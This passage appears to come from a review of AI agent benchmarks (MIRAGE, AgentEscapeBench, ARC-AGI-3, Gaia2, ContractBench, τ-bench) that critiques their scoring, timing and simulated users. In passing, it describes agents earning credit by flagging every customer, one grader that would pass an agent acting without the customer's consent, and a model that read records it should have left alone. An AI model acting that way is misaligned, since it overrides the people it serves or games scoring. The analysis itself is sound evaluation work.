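The Wikipedia investigation scores are almost identical because the environment automatically loads the article in question, which can be on the required list. An agent that opens nothing else then gets a third or a quarter of the points. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge this minimum score, and another of their analyses suggests that it accounts for the whole score. They recalculated each task's score with each required page removed in turn. On Wikipedia, the lowest recalculated score averaged 0.0 for every model, which is possible only if no agent opened more than one required page in any task.

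This analysis was meant to show that the ranking of models doesn't depend on which pages are on the list. The average over all removals reproduced the original ranking perfectly, but it always will, because it equals the original score. If an agent opened one of three required pages, its score is 1/3. Removing each page in turn gives 0, 1/2 and 1/2, which also average 1/3. The analysis also starts from different shopping scores than the main results. Mistral Large has 17.3% instead of 38.8%, which moves it from fourth place to last.

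The floor undermines one of the paper's main conclusions. Hints improved investigation on Wikipedia but not decisions, and Sakib and colleagues infer from this that agents "collapse" when evidence contradicts a first impression. But each task has three or four required pages, so the 3.2-point improvement in investigation amounts to one extra page in every eight to ten tasks. The agents almost never opened the contradicting evidence, so they can hardly have mishandled it.

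The agents often decided correctly anyway. In the Wikipedia tasks where a different article contradicts the edit, decision accuracy was 76.6%. The clearest case is a group of forum tasks that pair a post with an image that disproves it. For example, the image in a post about a fire beside the Eiffel Tower shows a tower in Osaka. The agents received only text and couldn't see the images. Their reasoning accuracy on these tasks was 1.5%, but their decision accuracy was 64.2%. These tasks therefore lack task validity.

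Sakib and colleagues report that decision accuracy exceeds reasoning accuracy in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and domain, though their results table shows 21. That comparison alone proves little, because the two scales differ and a guess among a few verdicts is often right. Together with the image tasks, though, it suggests that models made many correct decisions without using the hidden evidence.

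Partial credit is one reason. Of GPT-5.1's 32.4 points in the shop, 22.4 came from acceptable substitutes, which works out to 5 exactly right decisions and 14 substitutes in 50 tasks. Counting only exact answers changes the ranking of models slightly for the forum, where the old and new rankings correlate at 0.94, but considerably for the shop (0.58) and Wikipedia (0.33).

Some partial credit is reasonable, since passing a suspicious order to a human is often sensible, and reviewers agreed with 94% of the substitutions they checked. But in the shop, flagging a customer for monitoring counts as a substitute for three different right answers, so an agent can earn credit by flagging everyone. Approval is also right in only three of the 50 shopping tasks that the paper documents in detail, which is far from the balance needed to make surface cues useless. Running an agent that always gives the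 same verdict would show how much these two features can add to a score.

Some hidden pages also leave the agent with no judgment to make. The note in Diana Foster's history ends with an instruction to approve, and another case includes a note instructing staff not to question the customer. An agent that sensibly stops after finding such a note still gets a low investigation score for leaving the other required pages unopened. These examples come from categories outside the ten used in the experiments, so they may not be typical of the scored tasks.

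The measure of invented evidence can err in both directions. The program looks for literal matches, so it can count a 50% return rate as invented even if the agent correctly calculated it from 15 returns in 30 orders. It also passes a guess that matches the designers' facts, even if the agent never opened the page.

The experiments cover 115 of the 750 tasks: 35 from Wikipedia, 50 from the shop and 30 from the forum. A single task therefore changes a score by two to three points, so most of the gaps between models ranked next to each other could be due to chance. The figures for individual categories come from only five to seven tasks each.

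### State revealed piece by piece through tools

An agent in MIRAGE can stop too early without noticing, whereas an agent in an escape room can see that the door is still locked. *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 270 escape-room puzzles in which the agent uses tools to get from the first clues to a final answer. In a simple invented example, a slip of paper contains a coded word, a decoding tool turns it into a password, and the password opens a locker that holds another tool. The agent sees the new tool only after opening the locker.

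A program generates each puzzle backward from the final lock. It adds a tool or object to supply each input the lock needs, then does the same for the inputs of those tools, until only starting values remain. Running all the tools forward gives the one correct answer, and a language model writes a story that contains the clues. The designers therefore know every dependency and can count how many steps an agent completed before it failed.

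The number of tools and objects sets the difficulty. Each of the first four levels has 60 puzzles, and the last has 30. The table shows the percentage solved by people and by three models. Of the sixteen models, Guo and colleagues ran only these three at every level.

| | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 81.7 | 80.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 71.0 | 60.0 |
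| GPT-5.4 | 96.7 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 60.0 | 13.3 |

Guo and colleagues see the declines as a failure to generalize, but longer puzzles also give agents more chances to make a mistake. An agent that solves 90% of the smallest puzzles, and keeps the same error rate per step in larger ones, would solve 0.9⁵ = 59% of puzzles five times the size. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 60%, so the extra length is enough to explain its decline. The same calculation predicts 85% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both solved far fewer, so they did become less reliable per step. People did too, since they solved fewer than the predicted 92%. The top level has only 30 puzzles, so a score of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 75%.

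At the top level, Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 94.9% of the hidden tools and objects but solved only 60% of the puzzles, so it often failed after finding nearly everything. MiniMax-M2, a weaker model, completed 43% of the steps in the 20-part puzzles but only 5% of the puzzles. These failures come from losing clues and combining results incorrectly. New objects appear only after the agent solves the step before them, so the discovery rate does not measure curiosity.

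The difficulty level is the number of parts, which only loosely indicates the length of the chain. Twenty-five parts could form one long chain or several short ones that meet at the end. Larger puzzles also contain more text and more possible inputs, so the decline may not be due to long dependencies alone. To isolate their effect, a designer could keep the number of parts fixed and vary only the length of the longest path through them.

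After a failed call, the agent gets feedback that identifies which inputs were wrong, which makes some steps easier than they look. A tool with three inputs and ten candidates for each has 1,000 possible combinations, but the agent can test candidates for all three inputs at once and needs at most ten attempts. Some models used the feedback much better than others. In the smallest puzzles, on steps that depended only on information visible at the start, efficient models needed fewer than two attempts on average, while GPT-5 needed nearly five.

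### Rules the agent has to infer by acting

In the escape rooms, the agent can read a description of each tool. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, instead don't tell the agent how some objects work. In their grid game, the agent sees a 5 × 5 window of squares and must collect three key fragments and leave through a door. Some squares are marked R, without explanation. If the agent has plenty of energy, using an R square produces a fragment half the time. If energy is low and a hazard is next to the square, the square becomes a hazard too. Otherwise it becomes empty.

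The agent can use energy to get information. Scanning widens its view for one step, and measuring reveals what nearby unresolved squares contain. An agent that scans or measures too much makes the R tiles less useful.

Five models played 50 games on each size of grid. The table shows the percentage they won.

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
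| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka note that the best model changes with grid size, and suggest that weaker models sometimes have the better strategy for the conditions. Chance would explain the changes just as well. On the smallest grid, first and second place differ by one game. Even the 14-point gap between the two Gemini models on the middle grid could arise by chance in 50 games.

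The game gives an agent little opportunity to learn the hidden rule. The default setup has two R tiles and two visible fragments, so the agent has to get the third fragment from an R tile or an unresolved square. If an R tile produces nothing, the agent can't tell whether it misunderstood the rule or was unlucky, and it may have only one more tile to try. On a map with only those two tiles and no unresolved squares, even a player who knew the rule would get the third fragment in at most 1 − 0.5² = 75% of games. We would need such a player's score to know how far 50% is from the best possible result.

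The main experiment also combines the hidden rule with misread squares, failed moves, spreading hazards and changes during the game, so a loss could come from any of them. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested the factors separately, but with only five games per setting.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) comes closer to testing rule inference alone. Its games are played on a grid of 64 × 64 colored cells, and the agent gets no instructions, rules or goal. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes one game in which clicking a tile changes its color. The player has to discover that small patterned tiles show which of their neighbors should match a reference color and which should differ from it. Later levels add controls that change several tiles at once.

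The designers took several steps to ensure that only exploration and inference would help:

- The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and green never means "go". Players need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.
- Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions together.
- An agent that acts at random for a million steps must not complete any level after the introductory one.
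- People have to be able to solve every game, usually within minutes.

Only completed levels earn credit, later levels count more, and the score falls if the agent needs more actions than people did. Thinking and using tools outside the game don't count as actions, but every experiment in the game uses one, so an agent does best by choosing informative experiments.

In March 2026, leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Many smaller models remain near the bottom, including Claude Haiku 5.5, which was released in October and scores 2.82%.

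These scores depend heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model select notes to carry forward. Its provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports recent results with the standard harness, and the table compares them with the best results that ARC Prize lists.

| Model | Standard harness | Best listed result |
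|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The gaps are much larger than the few points by which repeated runs differ. A model that loses its earlier reasoning may have to use up actions repeating experiments. It can then appear to have failed to infer a rule that it had worked out and forgotten. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports such a case for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained and long histories were condensed.

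A harness can also organize the experiments. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reports a score of 75.56 on the public competition leaderboard with an open model running offline on limited hardware. Each agent tests its ideas about the rules in short batches of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many design and training choices, so we can't tell from it how much the files contributed. Lehmann and Vahdati note that harnesses developed with human guidance had already reached 100 on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Developers can study those games, though, so a private set is a better test of how an agent handles unfamiliar rules.

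### What synthetic worlds gain and lose

A synthetic world gives the designer control over what the agent can know and do. In AgentEscapeBench, a program computes the right answer, so no one has to make a subjective scoring decision, such as giving 0.8 for escalating a case. In ARC-AGI-3, designers can run a million random steps to show that luck is not enough to succeed. Such guarantees are harder to make for realistic tasks. The Wikipedia tasks in MIRAGE use 103 obscure articles to keep models from answering from memory, but agents still made correct decisions without opening the evidence.

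An agent in an escape room or a game without instructions knows that something is missing, whereas a refund ticket can look complete even when it isn't. MIRAGE mainly asks whether an agent will look further when nothing prompts it to, which a puzzle can hardly test. An agent could score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and still refuse the customer's $80 refund because the carrier's status was "delivered". Claude Sonnet 5.5 illustrates this difference between ability and habit. It scores 72% on ARC-AGI-3, but in Zhang's time-travel stories it often read records that it should have left alone, until a note explained the consequences.

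ARC Prize argues in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that its games make the same demands as real tasks: novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. This is plausible for an agent facing unfamiliar software. It is less plausible for an agent handling refunds, which needs to know that drivers sometimes scan a parcel as delivered before they deliver it. ARC-AGI-3 deliberately excludes such knowledge. The broader claim would need evidence that agents with higher scores in the games also do better in unfamiliar real tasks, using the same harness for both.

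Designers can bring some of the control of synthetic worlds into realistic tasks by writing them in pairs. A second version of Diana Foster's case would keep the same ticket but add 15 refunds for worn clothing to her order history, changing the right decision from approval to refusal. If a pair counts as solved only when both decisions are right, an agent that ignores the history and gives the same answer each time scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores 25% on average.

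## Making the right plan change during the task

Nothing changes while the agent investigates either version of Diana Foster's case, but in real work the facts often change. An agent may open the right log and correctly conclude that a refund is due, and then the courier finds the parcel and delivers it. To test whether agents can cope with this, a designer has to build such changes into the task.

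### Five causes of a changed plan

For each cause, the designer decides in advance when it happens, how the agent can find out, and whether the agent can still recover.

| Cause | In the refund tasks | When it happens | How the agent finds out | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | The log contradicts the carrier's status | When the agent opens the log | By looking | Possible until it pays or refuses |
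| Event in the world | The courier delivers the lost parcel | At a set time, or after a set action | From a notification, or only by checking again | Possible if the shop can still stop the payment |
| Changed request | The customer now wants a new grinder instead | After a set message from the agent | From the customer, perhaps in vague words | Possible if a grinder is in stock |
| Failed tool | The refund tool pays nothing | On the first call, or at random | From an error message, or only by checking the database | By trying again, by using another tool, or not at all |
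| Passing deadline | The payment authorization expires | A set time after the agent receives it | From the tool's output, or from an error when it is too late | Possible if the agent can request another |

New evidence leaves everything the agent read earlier true, but an event in the world can make some of it out of date, so the agent may need to reopen a log it has already read. A notification makes this easy, because the agent only has to react. Without one, the agent has to decide to check again, which is reasonable to expect only if something suggested that the facts might change.

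A change has to happen before agents usually finish the task. In the grid game by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, conditions such as the reliability of movement can shift every 25 steps, and the agent's own abilities change after 100. But on the smallest grid, GPT-5 mini's wins took 23 steps on average, so it probably won many games before the first shift. Across all grids, the average length of a win for the four stronger models ranged from 23 to 85 steps, so most of their wins probably came before the change at step 100.

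Irreversible actions can make a task unfair. Suppose one agent correctly pays a refund at 2:00, and the courier delivers the parcel at 2:10. A slower agent learns of the delivery before paying and correctly refuses. If the grader accepts only a refusal, it penalizes the first agent for being quick. The designer can trigger the delivery before any agent can pay, or accept both outcomes.

### Why long tasks and changing worlds are not enough

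A long task doesn't always require an agent to change its plan. Canceling forty orders listed in a request takes at least forty actions, but the agent could write them all down before starting. If a sequence written beforehand succeeds, no decision depended on what the agent observed.

To check whether the right plan changes during a task, a designer needs to test whether one sequence of actions works for every task that looks the same at the start. Testing a single task isn't enough, because every solvable task has some sequence that works. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which makes published benchmarks run on common software, reports that the reference sequences for Gaia2, a benchmark for phone assistants, pass all 800 of its public scenarios, but the people who wrote those sequences knew what was going to happen.

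The world can also change without requiring a new plan. *FD-Bench* (Zhu, Zheng and Jin, 2025) tests whether models can escape from a room where a fire spreads by fixed rules. It includes only maps where the fire's spread changes the length of the shortest route. GPT-4 found a safe route on 74.8% of maps without spreading fire and 8.8% with it. But the models watched the fire for six rounds and then wrote down their whole route. This tests prediction, since a model that predicts the fire correctly never has to revise its route.

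### Pairs of tasks that differ by one event

The paired-task design tests whether an agent changes its plan for the right reason. Two tasks are identical up to a certain step, and then an event occurs in only one of them.

For example, in two tasks the log shows that the grinder came back to the warehouse, so the agent should pay. In one task, nothing else happens. In the other, a notification arrives before the agent can pay and says that the warehouse sent the parcel out again and the customer signed for it, so the agent should now refuse. As with the two versions of Diana Foster's case, the pair counts as solved only if the agent decides correctly in both tasks.

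If an agent revises its plan in a share d of the tasks with an event and a share f of those without one, it gets (d + 1 − f)/2 of the tasks right. It solves d(1 − f) of the pairs if its two attempts in each pair are independent.

| Behavior | Tasks right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Never revises | 50% | 0% |
| Always revises | 50% | 0% |
| Revises at random half the time | 50% | 25% |
| Revises after 60% of events, and in 10% of tasks without one | 75% | 54% |
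| Revises after 90% of events, and in 40% of tasks without one | 75% | 54% |
| Revises exactly when the event occurs | 100% | 100% |

An agent that misses many events can get the same scores as one that often overreacts, so designers should also report d and f.

If the only notification in a pair of tasks is the one that matters, an agent can succeed on both by changing its plan whenever any message arrives. The task without the event should therefore include a similar message about someone else's parcel.

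A benchmark also has to ensure that no single plan is right both when conditions change and when they don't. In an example from FD-Bench, the shortest route is eight steps when fire doesn't spread and ten when it does. The ten-step route is open in both cases, so an agent that always took it would reach the exit every time.

Finally, an agent may behave differently in two runs even before the event. The designer can avoid this by running the shared part once, saving the agent's context and the state of the environment, and continuing each run from a copy.

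### Gaia2: a phone that keeps running while the agent thinks

*ARE* (2025) describes Agents Research Environments, a platform Meta built for worlds that change on their own. The platform treats everything that happens as an event, including the agent's tool calls, a friend's message and the user's next request. Designers can schedule an event for a fixed time or for some time after another event. They can also make an event conditional, such as a ride cancellation that occurs only if the agent has booked a ride.

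The clock keeps running while the model generates its next action, so the situation may change before a slow agent acts. If the agent chooses to wait, the simulation jumps from event to event, so simulated hours take only minutes to run.

Designers also choose which events trigger notifications. At the lowest level, only messages from the user trigger them. The medium level adds emails, other messages and calendar events, and the highest level includes all events. Gaia2, the benchmark Meta built on ARE, uses the medium level.

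Gaia2 simulates a phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. In one example, a user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from their mother and forward it to their father. The agent asks her in the chat app and looks there for her answer. She replies by email instead, so the agent has to stop searching the chat and use the email.

People wrote 800 scenarios, 160 for each of five abilities. Another 320 scenarios are modified copies that test tolerance of noise and collaboration with other agents.

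| Ability | Example | Main reason to change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Add a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger | None after reading the contacts |
| Search | Find the city where most of the user's friends live | New evidence |
| Ambiguity | Schedule yoga every day at six, and ask about conflicts | New evidence and the user's answer |
| Adaptability | Arrange to view a property with a friend, and switch if she suggests another | A reply to the agent's own message |
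| Time | Ask colleagues who will order a cab, and order one if nobody answers within three minutes | A passing deadline |
| Noise | Do other tasks while tools fail and irrelevant events occur | A failed tool |
| Agent2Agent | Do other tasks when a separate agent runs each app | Depends on the original task |

In the noise scenarios, tools fail with probability 0.1 by default, and ten irrelevant events occur per minute. If failures are independent, an agent that makes 20 calls has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of at least one failure. The irrelevant events help catch agents that overreact, but the combined score doesn't separate overreaction from poor recovery after a failed call. For the adaptability scenarios, a designer could add a paired version in which the friend replies that the original property suits her.

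To verify an attempt, ARE compares the agent's *write actions*, which are those that change something, with a reference list. The agent can read as much as it likes. A program first checks that the agent used each writing tool exactly as often as the reference does. It then looks for a match for each reference action:

- Exact details, such as which email the agent answered, must be identical. A model judge compares free text.
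- An action must come after the actions it depends on.
- If the scenario sets a time, the action must fall within a tolerance window around it.

These checks run at the end of every turn, and one unmatched action fails the scenario. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) compared the program's verdicts with human labels for 450 attempts and found that they agreed 98% of the time. A model judge given all the actions and criteria at once agreed with people only 72% of the time.

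This is stricter than a final-state check. An agent that puts an appointment in the wrong place and then corrects it ends with the right calendar but fails the scenario. Meta did this deliberately, because getting something right the first time can matter for safety. But Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), who translated the benchmark in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, found that counting actions penalizes harmless corrections. Fixing a mistake is one way of changing a plan successfully, so it would be useful to report corrected attempts separately.

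### What the Gaia2 results show about speed

The table shows the percentage of scenarios that each of five agents from 2025 solved, averaged over three runs. "Minimal", "low" and "high" are settings for how much GPT-5 reasons before it acts.

| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Noise | Agent2Agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 17.9 | 42.1 |
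| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 62.1 | 60.6 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 31.2 | 32.5 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 28.3 | 24.6 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9 | 26.2 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 18.2 |

GPT-5 scored higher at the high setting than at the minimal setting for every ability except Time, where its score fell from 5.2% to zero. To find out why, Froger and colleagues repeated the Time scenarios in an "instant" mode, where every action takes one simulated second regardless of how long the model thinks. In this mode, GPT-5 (high) solved 34.4% of the scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4 without extended thinking rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Replacing the original Time result with the instant one would raise GPT-5 (high)'s overall score from 42.1% to 47.0%.

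GPT-5 still failed two thirds of the Time scenarios in instant mode. Some of them require several actions at almost the same moment, but the standard harness allows only one tool call per step. Those scenarios may be impossible for any model in that harness, which would be a failure of task validity.

An agent can also fail because of the turn rules. A turn ends when the agent reports to the user, so if it reports before the three minutes are over, just to say that it has asked its colleagues about the cab, it ends the turn too early. The agent may not have known this rule, even though the mistake looks like a failure to track time. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), which trained a model on Gaia2, changed the prompt to clarify when to report and when to wait for notifications.

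More recent results are hard to compare with these. The newest entry on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* is from September 30, 2025, and GPT-5 (high) ranks first. *Nex-N1* (2025) later reported 29.5% for a further-trained version of DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 21.9% for DeepSeek V3.1 on the leaderboard.

In August 2026, Caciolai and colleagues published results for newer models on four of the abilities. Scores were highest on search, followed by execution, adaptability and ambiguity. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62.2%, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Kimi 2.6 scored close to zero in the harness used for the other models, so Caciolai and colleagues ran it in another one. GPT-5 (high) had averaged 60.3% on the same abilities in 2025, but comparing that with Gemini's score can't show how much models have improved, because the newer results used a different harness and counted a scenario as solved if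 any of three attempts succeeded. The comparison also leaves out Time, where the older models did worst.

### ContractBench: information that expires

A Time scenario sets a deadline for the task, but a piece of information can have its own deadline. A payment service might give an agent a code that works for only 90 seconds. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRACTBENCH*, built 33 tasks around such codes, links and tokens. If a tool issues an item at time t and it remains valid for a period τ, the agent has to use it at a time t′ such that

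t ≤ t′ < t + τ

The agent also has to pass the item on character for character. Other tasks limit how often the agent may call a service, or require the agent to wait during scheduled maintenance.

A virtual clock controls the time, and a seed fixes every random detail, so the same task and seed always give the same setup. Wang and colleagues wrote a reference solution for every task and ran each one with ten seeds. All 330 runs passed, which shows that the tasks are solvable. When an agent fails, the program labels the failure, for example as "expired before use" or "rate limited".

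The study gave each of 38 models three attempts per task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 77.8%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 74.8% and GPT-5 at 70.7%. GPT-5.1 scored 48.5%, mainly because it made more errors in handling exact values. Its lower score had little to do with time, and 24 of the 33 tasks combine deadlines with exact copying, so the overall score does not measure how well an agent handles deadlines.

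Meeting a deadline does not always require a new plan either. An agent that always requests a fresh code just before using it would avoid many expired codes. Running that habit as a reference policy would show how much more the tasks require. The tasks with call limits are probably harder to solve this way, because the agent has to respond to a refusal by waiting. On one of them, GPT-4o averaged 0.80 and GPT-5 scored zero. Wang and colleagues attribute such reversals to stronger models retrying too aggressively.

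Wang and colleagues also tested whether the failure labels help an agent to recover. GPT-5.1 retried 42 failed attempts and succeeded in 6 without a hint, 8 with the correct label and 5 with a wrong one. They conclude that the labels carry a useful signal, but the difference of three successes between correct and wrong labels could easily be chance. The labels didn't help with deadline failures, where knowing that it was too late doesn't tell an agent how to be on time.

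### Interactive Visual Gym: scheduled mistakes and changes of mind

In some tasks, the person the agent is helping causes the change. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which an assistant watches images of a simulated user, played by a second model, and gives advice as the user cooks, tidies an apartment or changes phone settings. The benchmark has 315 scenarios with scheduled events, including errors (such as adding the wrong ingredient or forgetting a step) and changes of plan (such as modifying the recipe or starting a side task).

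Each event starts when the user reaches a certain point in the task. The harness then takes control of the user's actions to make the event happen. After an error, the harness returns control once the user accepts the assistant's correction. The assistant succeeds if the user finishes within twice the time of an error-free run plus an allowance for the events. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average across the three settings, at 53.5%.

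To find out how realistic the simulated users are, Zheng and colleagues had 45 people do the cooking tasks in the same simulator. The participants made the kinds of errors the benchmark includes: preparing ingredients incorrectly, leaving out or repeating steps, and assembling food in the wrong order. This supports the choice of errors, but not their frequency or timing, which the designers set. People in a real kitchen may also make mistakes that the simulator doesn't allow.

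Simulated users disagreed with the assistant about as often as real users did (a similarity of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match), but they spoke far more often (a similarity of 0.05). An assistant tested with simulated users may therefore get more clues about a change of plan than a quieter person would give it.

The model that plays the user also affects the success rate. In a separate training experiment on cooking tasks, untrained Qwen3.5-4B succeeded in 33.3% of attempts when Gemini 3.7 Flash played the user and in 64.4% when Gemini 3.8 Flash did.

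The assistant's speed matters too, because the user keeps moving while it generates advice. The simulation divides time into ticks and rounds each delay up to a whole number of ticks. In the apartment, a tick lasts 1.2 seconds and the user walks one meter per tick. Advice that takes five seconds arrives after ⌈5/1.2⌉ = 5 ticks, when the user may be five meters farther along. The table shows the percentage of cooking tasks completed in time with a fixed delay of two ticks and with the measured delay.

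| Assistant | Fixed delay | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.9 | 33.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.1 | 31.8 |
| Muse Glimmer | 40.7 | 42.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.2 | 28.4 |

Measured delays move Muse Glimmer, a model with downloadable weights, from well behind Gemini 4 Argon to first place.

### Choosing between realistic and repeatable events

In real use, a slow assistant misses opportunities, and different messages get different replies. If a benchmark reproduces this, two agents, or the same agent on two attempts, can face different events in the same task. Designers must decide how much to let an agent's speed and actions affect what happens.

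The simplest solution is to stop the clock while the agent thinks, as τ-bench does. Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, advances time only when the agent acts and delivers new events in a batch each morning. Stopping the clock makes runs easier to compare, but it doesn't penalize an agent for thinking for an hour.

If a benchmark counts a fixed time for each action, such as one second in Gaia2's instant mode, it can set deadlines without making the score depend on server speed. Using measured time is more realistic, but the results are harder to reproduce. By default, Gaia2 pauses the clock while the model responds, then advances it by the response time, excluding delays from repeated server errors. Responses can still be slower when the server is busy.

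Zheng and colleagues ran models such as Muse Glimmer on their own hardware and used the leading commercial models over the internet, so the delays they measured depend on how each model was run as well as on the model itself. Like Froger and colleagues, they report results with both fixed and measured delays, which shows how much of a low score is due to slowness.

Designers also have to choose what triggers an event. If it occurs at a fixed time or step, a fast agent may be almost finished while a slow one has barely started. Tying the event to progress, as Interactive Visual Gym does, makes it occur at the same point in the task for everyone, but it never happens if the user doesn't get that far. Interactive Visual Gym's detection rate covers only errors that were triggered, so two assistants' rates can be based on different sets of errors. Designers should report how many events each agent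 faced.

An agent's results can vary between runs even when every scheduled event arrives on time. Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026) built *SCLATE*, a platform whose clock runs in real time while an agent works and skips the idle periods. They ran 50 Gaia2 scenarios seven times on each of three software setups, all with Claude Haiku 4.5. Every event arrived on time in all three setups, but runs of the same scenario sometimes had different outcomes. Outcomes differed about as often between runs on one setup as between runs on SCLATE and runs on the original software.

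## Hiding information in a simulated user

The simulated users in Interactive Visual Gym spoke far more often than real users. This is most harmful when the user knows the fact that decides the task, because the agent is supposed to get that fact by asking. τ-bench has used this design since 2024, giving its simulated customer instructions that the agent cannot see.

### One τ-bench task from start to finish

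In one retail task, Yao and colleagues prompt the customer model to play Mei Davis, who lives in ZIP code 80217. Mei wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, and she should mention both requests together. If she can have only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The prompt also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief.

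The agent has a policy document and 15 tools, seven of which change the database. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The agent can look up orders and prices, but it can't see Mei's instructions, which describe how she wants to choose. The customer model can't see the database or the agent's tool calls, so it lacks the prices on which her choice depends.

In a successful attempt, Mei might begin by asking for the return and the exchange. The agent asks for her name and ZIP code, finds her account, and reads the order and the prices of other beds and chairs. It explains that she has to choose between the two, and that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. She picks the return, and the agent confirms the details and calls the return tool. The customer model then ends the conversation by sending a stop signal.

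A program checks whether the final database matches the one that would result from the correct action, returning the bottle and refunding Mei's credit card. It also searches the agent's messages for both amounts, and the attempt passes only if both checks succeed. An agent would also pass if it mentioned both amounts but assumed Mei wanted the larger saving and returned the bottle without her consent. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their grader can miss such violations.

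The comparison works only if the instructions lead to a single correct database. If they left the payment method open, the customer model could choose a different one in each attempt. Yao and colleagues therefore revised the instructions after reading test conversations, and ran GPT-4 Turbo at least 40 times on each retail task to find tasks it rarely solved. Later audits still found faulty tasks and answer keys.

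In 2024, the best model, GPT-4o, solved 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Sierra, the company that develops the benchmark, released τ³-bench in March 2026, with corrections to the older tasks. By then, text agents with reasoning reached about 85% on the customer-service tasks that Sierra also uses to test voice agents. The new banking tasks were much harder: GPT-5.2 solved about 25% of them, and about 40% when it received the exact documents it needed. Sierra has since reported about 63 points of headroom, which implies a best score near 37%. However, much of the hidden information in the banking tasks is in 698 company documents, so a low score is weak evidence that an agent questions customers badly.

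### When the customer can act too

The customer in τ-bench can only talk. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave the customer a simulated phone with 30 tools, half of which change something on it. The agent can use the phone company's records but can't see the phone. If mobile data fails because airplane mode is on, the agent has to ask the customer to check the status bar and then turn airplane mode off. They model this as a decentralized POMDP, in which two players with separate actions and observations share one changing state.

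This design puts the hidden facts in code instead of written instructions. A tool reports the phone's actual state, so the customer model mostly has to pass on what it reads. Tasks are combinations of faults, and each fault comes with a function that creates it, the tool calls that fix it and a test of the result. Fifteen groups of faults yield 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. A program confirms that the listed fixes solve each task and that the task stays unsolved if one is left out.

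Barres and colleagues also ran the tasks without a customer to measure how much the conversation adds to the difficulty, giving the agent a written ticket and direct control of the phone. With a customer, GPT-4.1 scored 18 points lower and o4-mini 25 points lower. Barres and colleagues attribute the drop to communication and coordination. But the ticket also contains the criteria for success, which a customer might not mention, so some of the drop may come from missing information.

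### How a simulator can spoil the test

A model that plays the customer can go wrong in at least four ways:

- **It tells too much too early.** If the customer's first message mentions that a neighbor may have taken the parcel in, the agent no longer has to ask.
- **It forgets or contradicts its instructions.** Mei might accept the exchange even though the return saves her more. In one τ-bench attempt, the customer approved a lamp that the agent recommended without checking its features.
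- **It helps the agent.** A customer who asks whether the agent has opened the order log is doing part of the agent's job.
- **It never gives up.** If the customer patiently answers the same question ten times, an agent can succeed through persistence that would drive real customers away.

Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations for simulator errors. They called an error critical if it made the task impossible to complete, and benign otherwise.

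| Tasks | Conversations | Critical errors | Benign errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13% | 34% |
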